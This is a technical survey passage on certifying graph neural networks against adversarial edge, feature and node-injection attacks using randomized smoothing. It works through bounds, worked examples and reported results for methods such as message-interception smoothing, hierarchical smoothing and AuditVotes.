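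For example, suppose the noise adds or removes the edge between each pair of nodes with probability 0.3, and the attacker changes a single pair. A noisy copy of the clean graph agrees with the clean graph at this pair with probability 0.7, and a noisy copy of the attacked graph does so with probability 0.3. If $y$ has 80% of the votes, the worst classifier predicts $y$ on all the copies that agree with the clean graph, which account for 0.7, and on enough of the remaining copies to make up the other 0.1. The remaining copies are $7/3$ times as common after the attack, so the share of $y$ on the attacked graph is $0.3 + 0.1 \cdot \tfrac73 \approx 0.53$. This is still a majority, so the prediction is robust. If $y$ had only 75% of the votes, which is below the threshold of 78.6%, its share would fall to 0.42 and there would be no certificate.

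The bound is the tightest possible using only the votes. If it fails to certify a prediction, there is a classifier with exactly the same votes whose majority the attacker can overturn. That classifier may be very different from a GNN, however, and the actual model may be robust well beyond its certified radius.

### Why one flip rate ruins a sparse graph

Lee and colleagues flip every entry at the same rate. This works for images but fails on graphs, because almost all pairs of nodes in a real graph have no edge. Bojchevski and colleagues calculated that a rate of only 1% adds about 79,000 random edges to Cora-ML, counting each direction separately. That is 28 per node, where the average node has 6. The same noise deletes about 80 of the 7,981 citations. A GNN that averages over neighbours then averages mostly over randomly added ones.

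This noise also gives very small certified radii. At a flip rate of 1%, certifying one change requires more than 99.5% of the votes, and even a million unanimous votes certify no more than two changes at 99% confidence. A higher rate would give larger radii but destroy what remains of the graph.

Two research teams still used uniform flips on graphs, at a default rate of 30%, and made this workable by restricting which pairs of nodes the attacker may change. *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) certifies a different task, community detection, which divides a graph into densely connected groups. An attacker may want to split a set of nodes that belong together or merge nodes that do not. Jia and colleagues fix such a set and define $f$ as 1 if the community detection algorithm puts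 every node in the set in the same group, and 0 otherwise. They then smooth $f$ like any other classifier.

In Jia and colleagues' experiments on networks of emails, co-authors and Amazon products, the attacker controls 100 random nodes and can change only the 4,950 pairs among them. The noise presumably covers the same pairs, since flipping 30% of all pairs in the co-author network would create about 15 billion edges. With the default settings of 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the method can certify at most 14 edge changes, even if every sample gives the same answer. The certificate also covers only whether the chosen nodes belong to the same community. Jia and colleagues leave open how to get a full set of communities from the smoothed method.

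Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, extended the method to GNNs and to more than two classes, and proved that the bound remains tight. Their attacker can change only the edges of the target node itself. With 50,000 samples, a smoothed GCN on Cora had these certified accuracies on 100 test papers, and a smoothed graph classifier had these on the MUTAG molecules:

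| Edges changed | Cora | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|
| up to 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| up to 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| up to 15 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Fifteen edges is a large budget for papers with four edges on average, but the guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewires the target's neighbours. At a flip rate of 30%, the target gains about 800 random neighbours in every noisy copy, and certifying 15 changes requires more than 99% of the votes. The papers with such certificates are therefore ones whose label hardly depends on which neighbours they have. The MUTAG figures are weaker than they look, because a model that gave every molecule the more common of the two labels would be right at least half the time and robust at every budget.

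Wang and colleagues also tried a flip rate of 50%, and certified accuracy no longer fell as the budget grew. At that rate each pair of nodes has an edge with probability one half whatever the original graph looked like, so the noisy copies contain no information about the original edges, and the smoothed GNN's predictions don't depend on them.

### Two rates, and very few regions

To solve the sparsity problem, Bojchevski and colleagues use noise that deletes each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and adds each missing one with a separate probability $p_+$. In one of their experiments on the citation graph Cora-ML, $p_-$ was 0.4 and $p_+$ was 0.00002. On average, this deletes about 3,200 edges and adds about 80, which leaves a sparser graph that still resembles the original.

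The bound needs the likelihood ratio of every possible noisy copy, and there are $2^{3{,}946{,}645}$ of them. Fortunately, only the pairs that the attacker changed matter. At every other pair the clean and attacked graphs agree, so the noise treats them identically and its probabilities cancel from the ratio. Suppose the attacker adds $r_a$ edges and deletes $r_d$, and let $q$ be the number of these $r_a + r_d$ pairs at which a noisy copy differs from the clean graph. The likelihood ratio is then

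$$\eta_q = \left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a}\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d}\lambda^{q}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p_-\,p_+}{(1-p_-)(1-p_+)}.$$

For a given $r_a$ and $r_d$, the ratio depends only on $q$, because each additional difference multiplies it by the same factor $\lambda$, whether the attacker added or deleted the edge. All the noisy copies therefore fall into $r_a + r_d + 1$ regions of constant ratio, one for each value of $q$ from 0 to the radius $r_a + r_d$. The number of regions doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

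Take an attacker who adds one edge and deletes another, with $p_- = 0.4$ and $p_+ = 0.1$. There are three regions:

| Changed pairs at which the copy differs from the clean graph | Probability, clean graph | Probability, attacked graph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.074 |

The first row's 0.54, for example, is the chance that the noise keeps the edge the attacker deletes, 0.6, times the chance that it does not add the edge the attacker adds, 0.9. If class $y$ has 90% of the votes, the worst classifier returns $y$ on the whole first row and on outcomes with total probability 0.36 in the second. The probability of $y$ on the attacked graph is then $0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40$, and the certificate fails. If $y$ has 97%, the worst classifier returns $y$ on the first two rows and on outcomes with total probability 0.01 in the third,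 which gives $0.04 + 0.42 + 0.01 \cdot 13.5 \approx 0.60$, and the certificate holds. It holds whenever $y$ has more than 96.3% of the votes.

This greedy procedure gives the exact minimum. As long as $p_- + p_+ < 1$, the ratio falls as $q$ rises, so the algorithm can go through the regions in order without sorting them. The probability of each region is the chance of getting $q$ heads from $r_a$ coins that land heads with probability $p_+$ and $r_d$ coins that land heads with probability $p_-$. This is a Poisson-binomial distribution, which a short recursion computes.

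Every attack with the same $r_a$ and $r_d$ has the same bound, whichever edges the attacker picks. One calculation therefore covers all of them, without the search for the worst graph that the relaxations and exact verifiers need. Two nodes with the same vote counts also have the same radii. The drawback is that an edge far from the target node counts as much as an edge at the node, even if the distant edge lies outside the receptive field and cannot affect the prediction.

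Lee and colleagues had grouped the noisy copies by how many entries of the whole input differ from the clean version and how many differ from the attacked version. For an input with $d$ entries, this can give $(d+1)^2$ regions, or about 16 trillion for Cora-ML. Bojchevski and colleagues get the same certificate as a special case when $p_- = p_+$. They compared running times on ImageNet, using an extension of their method to entries with more than two values. The certified accuracies were identical, but their calculation took 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days, not counting the time to collect the votes.

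Node features are just another list of zeros and ones, so the same method certifies changes to them. To cover both at once, Bojchevski and colleagues give the graph and the features separate flip rates and separate radii. The noise on the two is independent, so each region of the joint problem pairs one region for the edges with one for the features, and its probability and ratio are the products of theirs. With radii of $r_a, r_d$ for edges and $r_a', r_d'$ for features, there are

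$$(r_a + r_d + 1)(r_a' + r_d' + 1)$$

regions. Four radii of 10, for example, give 441.

### Estimating the votes

Computing the share $p$ exactly is infeasible because it would require running the GNN on every possible noisy copy. Bojchevski and colleagues use 1,000 random copies to guess the winning class and another million to estimate its share. They replace the estimate with a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, a standard confidence bound for the probability of a yes-or-no event. A lower share can only shrink the certificate, so the certificate holds if the true share is at least as large as the bound, which is true with a chosen probability such as 99%.

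The certified radius depends on the number of sampled copies. If 90% of the copies vote for $y$, the 99% lower bound on the true share is about 0.876 with 1,000 copies, 0.893 with 10,000, and 0.899 with a million. If certifying three deletions requires a bound above 0.892, as in a case below, 1,000 copies are too few and 10,000 are just enough.

The 99% confidence applies to each node separately. If someone certifies all 2,810 papers in Cora-ML this way, the lower bound could be too high for about 28 of them. Few of those would be vulnerable. An overestimated share matters only if the error lifts it across a threshold, and even then the GNN would have to behave like the worst-case classifier.

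With more than two classes, requiring the winner to keep more than half the votes after an attack is stricter than necessary, because it only has to beat the runner-up. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore also compute a multi-class certificate, which bounds the winner's share from below and every other class's share from above. For all these bounds to hold together with 99% confidence, each must hold at a higher confidence, which makes each slightly looser. For feature changes on Cora-ML, the multi-class certificate did better than the simpler one at most of the smaller radii but worse at large radii.

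Each noisy graph yields a vote for every node, which reduces the amount of sampling needed. Certifying all the test nodes of Cora-ML with a GCN took less than 25 minutes, or about 0.54 seconds per node, and nearly all of that time went to running the GNN. The samples are independent, so using more machines would reduce the time further. But ordinary predictions also require much more computation, because the smoothed classifier needs thousands of runs for a prediction that the base classifier makes in one.

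### When the noise only deletes edges

Setting $p_+ = 0$ makes the certificate simple enough to work out by hand. Write $p$ for the deletion rate, and suppose the attacker deletes $r$ edges. A noisy copy of the clean graph has lost all $r$ of them with probability $p^r$, and in that case it is also a possible copy of the attacked graph. With probability $1 - p^r$ it still has at least one of them, and no noisy copy of the attacked graph ever does. The worst classifier predicts $y$ on as many of these impossible copies as it can, since those votes vanish after the attack. If $y$ has a share $s$ of the votes, at least $s - (1 - p^r)$ must come from copies without any of the $r$ edges. These are $1/p^r$ times as common after the attack, so

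$$\rho = \frac{s - (1 - p^r)}{p^r}, \qquad \text{and } \rho > \tfrac12 \text{ exactly when } s > 1 - \frac{p^r}{2}.$$

Now suppose the attacker adds $r$ edges instead. The noise removes all of them again with probability $p^r$, and otherwise the GNN sees a graph that could never have come up before the attack. The votes on the clean graph reveal nothing about such graphs, so the bound assumes that all of them go against $y$. That leaves $\rho = s\,p^r$, and the certificate requires

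$$s > \frac{0.5}{p^r}.$$

The right-hand side soon exceeds 1, and no share of the votes is then enough:

| Changes | Deletions, $p = 0.6$ | Additions, $p = 0.6$ | Deletions, $p = 0.8$ | Additions, $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.82 | impossible | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.89 | impossible | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.94 | impossible | 0.80 | impossible |

So a deletion rate of 0.6 can certify at most one added edge, for any model on any graph, and a rate of 0.8 can certify at most three. A rate of 0.5 or less cannot certify any.

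Deletions have no such ceiling in principle, because $1 - p^r/2$ is always below 1, but the number of samples limits how many can be certified. If all of a million samples vote for $y$, the 99% lower bound on its share is $0.01^{1/1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.9999954. At $p = 0.6$, this bound certifies at most 22 deletions. Ten million unanimous samples would raise the limit only to 27, since each further deletion multiplies the tolerable error by 0.6.

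The multi-class certificate relaxes the thresholds but does not change the limit on additions. For deletions, the winner's lead over the runner-up must exceed $1 - p^r$. Suppose $y$ has 60% of the votes, the runner-up has 10%, and other classes share the rest. At $p = 0.6$, the simple rule requires 70% of the votes for one deletion, so it fails to certify the node. The multi-class certificate succeeds because the lead of 0.5 exceeds $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$.

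Deletion certificates are useful when an attacker may already have added edges. Deletion noise also helps in this case by weakening the influence of those edges on the vote. When Bojchevski and colleagues switched from mixed noise to pure deletion, the share of nodes they could certify against deletions rose substantially.

Certifying more additions requires noise that also adds edges, so that some sampled graphs contain the attacker's edges even before the attack. A tiny addition rate helps very little. With $p_- = 0.4$ and $p_+ = 0.00002$, certifying a single added edge requires more than 99.998% of the votes. A rate high enough to lower this threshold much fills a sparse graph with random edges.

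### Features, edges and three kinds of GNN

Bojchevski and colleagues smoothed GCN, GAT and APPNP models that they had trained on randomly altered inputs, with 20 labelled papers per class. Robustness was generally easier to certify against changed features than against changed edges, and it was hardest to certify against added edges. GAT was the most robust to changed features and APPNP to changed edges, perhaps because APPNP uses the edges only after it has scored each node. Bojchevski and colleagues judged that none of the three was really robust, especially against changes to the graph.

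They illustrate the value of separate flip rates with the following averages, which are for **changed features, not edges**. Each number is the largest certified radius of a GCN on Cora-ML, averaged over the nodes:

| Noise on the features | Words deleted | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| one rate: $p_- = p_+ = 0.1$ | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| keep a random 20% of entries, hide the rest | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| $p_- = 0.6$, $p_+ = 0.01$ | 9.99 | 3.38 |
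| $p_- = 0.8$, $p_+ = 0.01$ | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| $p_- = 0.8$, $p_+ = 0$ | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The single rate of 0.1 was the highest at which accuracy remained reasonable. Only about 1.8% of the entries in Cora-ML's feature matrix are ones, so even that rate adds far more words than it removes. The last row shows the trade-off in the deletion-only case, where the radius for deleted words is the largest in the table but the radius for added words averages 2.14 out of a possible three.

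Bojchevski and colleagues say that the gap between using one flip rate and using two is even wider for edges, but they do not report the numbers. The GCN's accuracy fell as edge noise increased, whereas moderate feature noise slightly improved it, much as dropout does in training. Allowing changes to both edges and features gave slightly smaller certificates than allowing either alone, and additions were again especially hard to certify.

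They also compared smoothing with the older certificates for specific architectures. On 50 test nodes of Cora-ML, smoothing certified many more nodes against edge deletions than the PageRank method with a global budget, even though smoothing counts undirected edges. For changed features, it did slightly better than the convex relaxation against deleted words and worse against added ones. These comparisons reflect differences between the classifiers as well as the certificates, because the older certificates apply to the base classifier and smoothing applies to the vote, which tends to be more robust. The PageRank bound is also loose with only a global budget. Smoothing has a clearer advantage in scope, since it covered whole-graph classification without any change to the theory. On MUTAG, it certified a large share of the molecules against both added and deleted edges, with $p_- = 0.4$ and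 $p_+ = 0.2$. Such a high addition rate is tolerable there because a molecule of 18 atoms has only about 150 pairs.

### Certified accuracy against changed edges

More recent experiments give exact figures for edges. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditVotes*, used plain smoothing with two flip rates as the baseline for a method of their own. They kept the test nodes out of the training graph, so that the GCN could not simply memorize the clean edges, and took 10,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. With deletion-only noise at a rate of 0.8, the baseline had these certified accuracies:

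| Graph | No deletions | 20 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 70.0% | 51.7% |
| Cora-ML | 78.1% | 48.8% |
| PubMed | 78.8% | 58.7% |

Twenty deletions can cut most papers off from all their neighbours, so a GNN that keeps its prediction under every such attack must be able to classify the paper largely from its own words. Training with noise teaches it to do this, because at a deletion rate of 0.8 a paper with six edges keeps about one. A large deletion radius therefore partly measures how little the smoothed model relies on the graph, so the MLP, which ignores edges, is a natural comparison. Gosch and colleagues' MLP had an accuracy of 74% on Cora-ML at any edge budget. Their set-up is different, but 74% is far above the smoothed model's certified accuracy of 48.8%.

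The results were far worse for added edges. To certify up to 20 additions, Lai and colleagues set $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$. Certified accuracy was 14.0% on Cora-ML and 14.7% on Citeseer at every budget from 0 to 20. A model that gave every paper the same label would do about as well, since Cora-ML has seven classes and Citeseer has six. On PubMed, the noisy graphs did not fit into memory.

The collapse happens because adding a fifth of all missing edges gives every paper in Cora-ML more than 500 random neighbours. The share of edges that join papers of the same class fell from 85% in the original graph to 17% in the noisy ones, and a GCN relies on neighbours having similar labels. Lai and colleagues note that even at $p_+ = 0.1$, the smoothed model's accuracy without an attack is below 50%. Their method repairs the noisy graphs before the GNN classifies them, which is one of several ways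 to make the base classifier more accurate on noisy graphs.

### Attacking the certificate instead of the label

An attacker may also want to destroy the certificates without changing the predictions. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) does this with a genetic algorithm. It keeps a collection of candidate edge changes, combines the most damaging ones, alters some of them at random and repeats. The algorithm needs no gradients, so it can directly minimize the share of nodes that the smoothed model certifies. To save time, it reuses the noisy copies of the clean graph and draws new noise only for the node pairs that a candidate changes.

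The attack targeted an adversarially trained GNN on Cora-ML, smoothed with $p_- = 0.4$ and $p_+ = 0.001$ and certified against three deletions. When the attacker could change 5% of the edges that touch the attacked nodes, certified accuracy dropped below the accuracy of an MLP. The smoothed model's accuracy did not change, so checking its predictions on labelled nodes would not have revealed the attack.

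Removing a certificate is easier than changing a label because it takes a smaller drop in the node's vote share. At these flip rates, a node needs about 96.8% of the votes to be certified against three deletions, so an attacker can remove its certificate by lowering its share from 98% to 95%. Changing its label would require lowering the share to about one half. The proofs remain valid, since each certificate applies to the graph on which the votes were taken, and on the altered graph the method correctly gives a weaker guarantee. But someone who trusts only certified predictions would lose many of them, even though the labels are as accurate as before.

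## Extensions of smoothing: intercepted messages, attackers who control nodes, and better-trained base models

Plain randomized smoothing treats the GNN as a black box, so a change far from the target node counts as much as one right beside it. It also counts single edges or single words, although someone with a fake account controls everything in that account. Later methods adapt the noise to such attackers or help the base classifier to cope with the noise. Their guarantees cover different attackers:

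| Method | What the attacker may do | What the radius counts |
|---|---|---|
| Message interception | rewrite all features of a few existing nodes | nodes |
| Hierarchical smoothing | change some features at a few existing nodes | nodes and features |
| Node-aware bi-smoothing | add new nodes with a few edges each | new nodes |
| Pair-dependent flip rates | add and delete edges | edges, separately for each group of pairs |
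| Denoising | add and delete edges | edges |

Radii in these units cannot be converted into one another. For example, a radius of one node in Cora-ML can cover changes to all 2,879 possible words of a paper but may not cover a single new citation.

### Will the attacker's message arrive?

Each layer of a GNN passes node features one step along the edges. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) interrupts this process with random noise that deletes each edge with probability $p_d$ and masks each node with probability $p_a$. Masking replaces all of a node's features with one fixed vector, which the model learns in training. The attacker controls up to $\rho$ nodes after training and can give them any features, but cannot change the edges.

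His features reach the target only if the noise leaves his node unmasked and at least one path to the target intact. In every noisy copy where no such message arrives, the GNN makes the same prediction as before the attack. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that at least one message arrives. The attack can then raise or lower the vote share of any class by at most $\Delta$. If $s_y$ is the share of the winning class and $s_c$ that of the runner-up, the prediction is robust when

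$$s_y - \Delta > s_c + \Delta.$$

The lead must therefore exceed $2\Delta$, and no certificate is possible once $\Delta$ reaches one half.

For a single controlled node $w$ other than the target, Scholten and colleagues bound this probability by

$$\Delta_w \le (1-p_a)\left[1 - \prod_{q}\left(1 - (1-p_d)^{|q|}\right)\right],$$

where $q$ runs over the paths from $w$ to the target that are no longer than the number of layers, and $|q|$ is the number of edges on the path.

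Suppose the attacker's node is two steps from the target, with $p_d = 0.3$ and $p_a = 0.8$. If there is only one path, both of its edges survive with probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$. The node is unmasked with probability 0.2, so $\Delta_w = 0.2 \cdot 0.49 = 0.098$, and the winning class needs a lead of 19.6 percentage points. With a second path through a different neighbour, at least one path survives with probability $1 - 0.51^2 \approx 0.74$, so $\Delta_w \approx 0.148$ and the required lead rises to 29.6 points.

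The formula is exact for one node and a two-layer GNN, because two such paths never share an edge. In deeper networks paths can overlap, and the formula then overestimates the attacker's chances, which is safe. For several nodes, the method takes the $\rho$ nodes with the highest probabilities and uses

$$\Delta \le 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\rho}(1 - \Delta_i).$$

This covers every choice of $\rho$ nodes without a search.

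### Radii by distance, and the gain from a sparser graph

Since $\Delta$ must stay below one half, the noise sets a ceiling on the radius even if every vote agrees. For the rates in the example, the ceilings are as follows, assuming that all controlled nodes have the same position relative to the target:

| Position of the attacker's nodes | Chance that one node's message arrives | Most nodes that can be certified |
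|---|---|---|
| direct neighbours, one path each | 0.140 | 4 |
| two steps away, one path each | 0.098 | 6 |
| two steps away, two paths each | 0.148 | 4 |

Attacker-controlled nodes are generally less dangerous when they are farther from the target, but a node two steps away with two paths to the target is slightly more dangerous than a direct neighbour with one. If the attacker controls the target itself, deleting edges does not help, and the attacker's features get through with probability 0.2.

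Scholten and colleagues used almost the same rates, $p_d = 0.31$ and $p_a = 0.794$, for a graph attention network on Cora-ML. Clean accuracy was 79%, and the guarantees were stronger against nodes farther from the target. The model also had a skip connection, which passes the target's own unmasked features directly to the output. This improves accuracy but gives up the guarantee against an attacker who controls the target. An MLP reads only the target's own features, so none of the attackers this version covers can affect it. Certified accuracy here therefore needs to be compared with that of an edge-blind model such as an MLP, as it does for edge changes.

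A sparser graph has fewer paths to interrupt. Scholten and colleagues preprocessed Cora-ML with a method that drops weak connections, which reduced the number of directed edges from 15,962 to 14,606. Certified robustness against nodes two steps away rose significantly, and clean accuracy stayed at 80%. They also tested deleting edges until the receptive field of every test node was a tree, so that they could compute $\Delta$ exactly. Accuracy fell from 79% to 77%. Exact computation added little, because a sensible attacker picks nodes on separate branches, where the formula is already accurate. The guarantee assumes that the attacker acts after the sparsification and cannot influence it.

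The ceiling also limits the benefit of taking more samples. With $p_d = 0.3$ and $p_a = 0.85$, the certificates on Cora-ML stopped improving after about 2,000 noisy copies, which took 17 seconds. Bojchevski and colleagues' certificates use a million copies and take up to 25 minutes, though they cover a different attacker.

The proof depends on knowing the paths, so it does not cover an attacker who creates new paths by adding edges. Accuracy can also drop on larger graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers in 40 classes, a smoothed GCN had a clean accuracy of only 53%.

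### Noise on a random subset of nodes

Masking hides a whole node even if the attacker changes only a few of its words, while ordinary feature noise damages every node even if the attacker controls only one. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) combines the two ideas. It selects each node with probability $p$, then adds noise only to the features of the selected nodes. An extra feature column marks the selected nodes. The attacker controls at most $r$ nodes after training and can add and delete a limited number of words there. The method could in principle cover edges, but the implementation for graphs covers only features.

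The proof splits the noisy copies into two groups. With probability $\Delta = 1 - p^r$, at least one attacked node escapes selection, so its row appears exactly as it is in the input. Such a copy of the clean graph can never be a copy of the attacked graph. The worst classifier gives all these votes to the winning class, since they vanish after the attack. In the remaining copies the noise covers every attacked node, and any existing certificate for that noise applies. The method therefore makes three calculations:

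1. Convert the vote share $s$ into a share among the remaining copies, $s' = (s - \Delta)/(1 - \Delta)$.
2. Use the existing certificate to find the lowest value $\rho'$ to which $s'$ can fall.
3. Multiply by $1 - \Delta$. The prediction is robust if the result exceeds one half.

Suppose an attacker deletes five words at one node, $p = 0.8$, and the noise deletes each word of a selected node with probability 0.9. If the winning class has 95% of the votes, then $\Delta = 0.2$ and $s' = 0.9375$. The deletion-only formula gives $\rho' \approx 0.89$, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.72, so the prediction is robust.

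The same attacker shows the trade-off between the three kinds of noise:

| Noise | Share of words the GNN still sees | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| delete 90% of words at every node | 10% | 70.5% |
| mask 80% of nodes | 20% | 70.0% |
| delete 90% of words at 80% of nodes | 28% | 82.3% |

Hierarchical noise leaves the GNN more words to use but requires a larger majority, so it helps only if the extra words make the votes agree more. If the attacker deletes twenty words instead of five, the hierarchical threshold rises to 96.4%, while the threshold for masking stays the same. If the attacker spreads the five deletions over five nodes, neither masking nor hierarchical noise can certify anything at these rates, because $0.8^5$ is less than one half. Noise at every node still gives the same guarantee as before.

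Scholten and colleagues tried 1,000 random settings of each method with graph attention networks on Cora-ML. Against an attacker who deletes up to 40 words at one node, hierarchical smoothing reached combinations of clean and certified accuracy that neither of the other methods reached. A selection rate of 0.81 was among the best. Without smoothing, the network's accuracy was 80%. The advantage was clearest when the attacker controlled few nodes but could change a lot at each, which fits the method's design.

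### Injected nodes

Creating a fake account is usually easier than taking over a real one. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) certifies against an attacker who adds up to $\rho$ new nodes, each with any features and at most $\tau$ edges. Limiting only the number of added edges would work badly here, because ten nodes with five edges each add 50 edges, far more than smoothing can certify when its noise only deletes individual edges.

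The noise therefore deletes whole nodes as well. It removes each edge with probability $p_e$ and each node, with all its edges, with probability $p_n$. An edge from an injected node disappears if the noise deletes the edge itself or the node at either end. The probability that all the attacker's edges disappear is

$$\tilde p = \Big(p_n + (1-p_n)\,(p_e + p_n - p_e p_n)^{\tau}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

In those copies the attack has no effect, provided that isolated nodes do not influence the rest of the graph. In all other copies, the proof assumes that the GNN votes for the runner-up. With shares $s_y$ and $s_c$ on the clean graph, the prediction is robust if

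$$\tilde p\,(s_y - s_c + 1) > 1.$$

This requires $\tilde p > \tfrac12$, even for a unanimous vote. Suppose the attacker adds nodes with five edges each. If the noise deletes only edges, at a rate of 0.9, all five edges of one node disappear with probability 0.59. All ten edges of two nodes disappear with probability 0.35, so two nodes are too many to certify. If the noise also deletes nodes at a rate of 0.9, the probability that all the added edges disappear is 0.995 for one node and 0.95 for ten. With ten nodes, a lead of just over five percentage points is enough.

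The results for attacks after training look excellent. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99% confidence, the smoothed GCN had these accuracies:

| Graph | Clean | 10 nodes, 5 edges each | 10 nodes, 10 edges each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 73.5% | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| Citeseer | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

However, noise this strong removes almost all of the graph. When both rates are 0.9, a paper with six neighbours keeps at least one of them in only 0.6% of the copies. In the rest it is isolated, and the GCN classifies it from its own words alone. Lai and colleagues report an average certified radius of about 100 injected nodes for Cora-ML, which requires rates about this high. They kept only settings in which clean accuracy exceeded that of an MLP, but at these rates the smoothed model predicts in much the same way as an MLP, which injected nodes cannot affect.

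The method also covers nodes injected before training, if the user trains a new model on every noisy copy of the graph. Lai and colleagues trained 1,000 such models. With ten injected nodes of five edges each, certified accuracy was 35.1% on Cora-ML and 32.1% on Citeseer, compared with clean accuracies of 77.0% and 73.4%. A variant that ignores votes from copies in which the target node is isolated raised certified accuracy to 55.4% and 42.8%, but it assumes that the attacker at most doubles any node's number of edges.

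There is reason to doubt the variant's figures. With $p_e = 0.1$ and $p_n = 0.9$, it supposedly certifies 42.9% of Cora-ML's test nodes against 20 injected nodes and 30.0% against 30. At those rates, the probability that all the attacker's edges disappear is 0.46 for 20 injected nodes and 0.32 for 30. A model that chose another class whenever at least one of these edges survived would therefore change its majority vote, and a black-box proof can't rule out such a model.

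### Different flip rates for different pairs

In whole-graph classification, *Certified Robustness of Graph Classification against Topology Attack with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) flips each pair of nodes between connected and unconnected with the same probability. But an attacker may find some pairs much easier to change than others, and noise on pairs the attacker cannot change reduces accuracy without adding protection. Osselin and colleagues, in *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification*, let the flip probability differ between pairs.

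The proof needs only a small change. Suppose a graph has two communities, and the noise flips pairs within a community with probability 0.1 and pairs between communities with probability 0.4. Each group then has its own regions, and they combine in the same way as the regions for edges and features. If the attacker changes $r_1$ pairs within communities and $r_2$ between them, there are

$$(r_1 + 1)(r_2 + 1)$$

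regions of constant ratio, and the usual greedy procedure finds the worst classifier. At these rates, the necessary vote shares are:

| Changes within communities | Changes between communities | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 94.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 96.3% |

A graph with 80% of the votes is therefore certified against one new link between communities but not against one within them. A single radius would hide this difference, so the certificate has to give a separate number for each group. The groups must also stay fixed under attack. If the defender computes the communities from edges that the attacker can change, an attack could alter the noise, and the proof would no longer apply.

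### Training for the noise

All these certificates depend on the base classifier's votes, so a classifier that handles noise better gives larger radii without any change to the proof. The usual way to get one is to train on noisy graphs. In both of their papers, Scholten and colleagues draw a new noisy copy of the graph in every training epoch.

The noise used in training need not match the noise used in certification, because the proof depends only on the latter. In the interception experiments, Scholten and colleagues got better combinations of accuracy and robustness when they masked fewer nodes in training. For example, the model with 79% clean accuracy was trained with 60% of nodes masked and 1% of edges deleted, then certified with rates of 79.4% and 31%. Attention networks also did better than GCNs under this noise, perhaps because a GCN's weights depend on node degrees, which random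 deletion changes.

*Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) applies smoothing to models that learn without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same node or graph, and a classifier can then use these vectors. The paper's method, RES, smooths by randomly dropping edges and addresses attackers who change the graph's structure. It works with four existing contrastive methods, for both node and graph classification. Dropping edges suits contrastive learning because many of its methods already train on altered graphs. But when the noise only deletes edges, the maximum number of added edges that can be certified remains low, however well the network learns to ignore the noise.

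### Repairing the noisy graph before the vote

When the smoothing noise adds a fifth of all missing edges, a GCN on Cora-ML does no better than guessing the same class for every node. Lai and colleagues' *AuditVotes* repairs each noisy graph before passing it to the GCN. In its threat model, the attacker can add or delete edges between existing nodes after training but cannot change the features.

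The repair scores how similar the words in every pair of papers are, once, before sampling starts. In each noisy graph, it then deletes edges between dissimilar papers and adds edges between very similar ones, with thresholds that depend on how many edges the noise is likely to have added and deleted. One version, JacAug, divides the number of words that two papers share by the number that occur in either. Another, SimAug, learns from the training graph which words best predict a citation. The repair and the GCN together form a base classifier, so the original certificate applies unchanged.

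The gains from SimAug were large, especially against additions. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy for 20 changed edges:

| Graph | Additions, plain | Additions, repaired | Deletions, plain | Deletions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 14.0% / 14.0% | 75.0% / 71.2% | 78.1% / 48.8% | 79.3% / 61.4% |
| Citeseer | 14.7% / 14.7% | 70.9% / 70.9% | 70.0% / 51.7% | 73.8% / 60.8% |
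| PubMed | out of memory | 80.0% / 80.0% | 78.8% / 58.7% | 80.0% / 66.2% |

The repair also shortened training and certification on Cora-ML from 9 minutes 46 seconds to 9 minutes 4 seconds, because the repaired graphs have fewer edges.

The results for added edges are less impressive for graph learning than they seem. On Citeseer and PubMed, certified accuracy is the same for 20 added edges as for none, as it would be if the model ignored the original edges. On Cora-ML, the noise leaves only about 3,200 of the original citations among nearly 800,000 random edges, and the repair selects edges using the words in the papers they connect. In the repaired graphs, 92% of edges join papers of the same class, compared with 85% in the original. The repair seems to build a new graph from the papers' features more than it recovers the original one.

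A GNN that used only such a feature-based graph would be immune to edge changes without any smoothing, so the smoothed model should be compared with that GNN as well as with an MLP. Compared with the MLPs that Gosch and colleagues trained in a different set-up, the smoothed model is clearly better only on PubMed. The paper's headline improvement of 409% on Cora-ML is relative to a baseline of 14%.

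### Discarding uncertain votes

*AuditVotes* also filters the votes, counting only those from noisy copies on which the GCN's confidence exceeds a threshold, since confident predictions are more often correct. Adding this filter to SimAug raised certified accuracy for 20 deletions from 61.4% to 66.7% on Cora-ML, from 60.8% to 65.9% on Citeseer and from 66.2% to 66.9% on PubMed. The filter made little difference against additions, except on Citeseer, where certified accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.6%.

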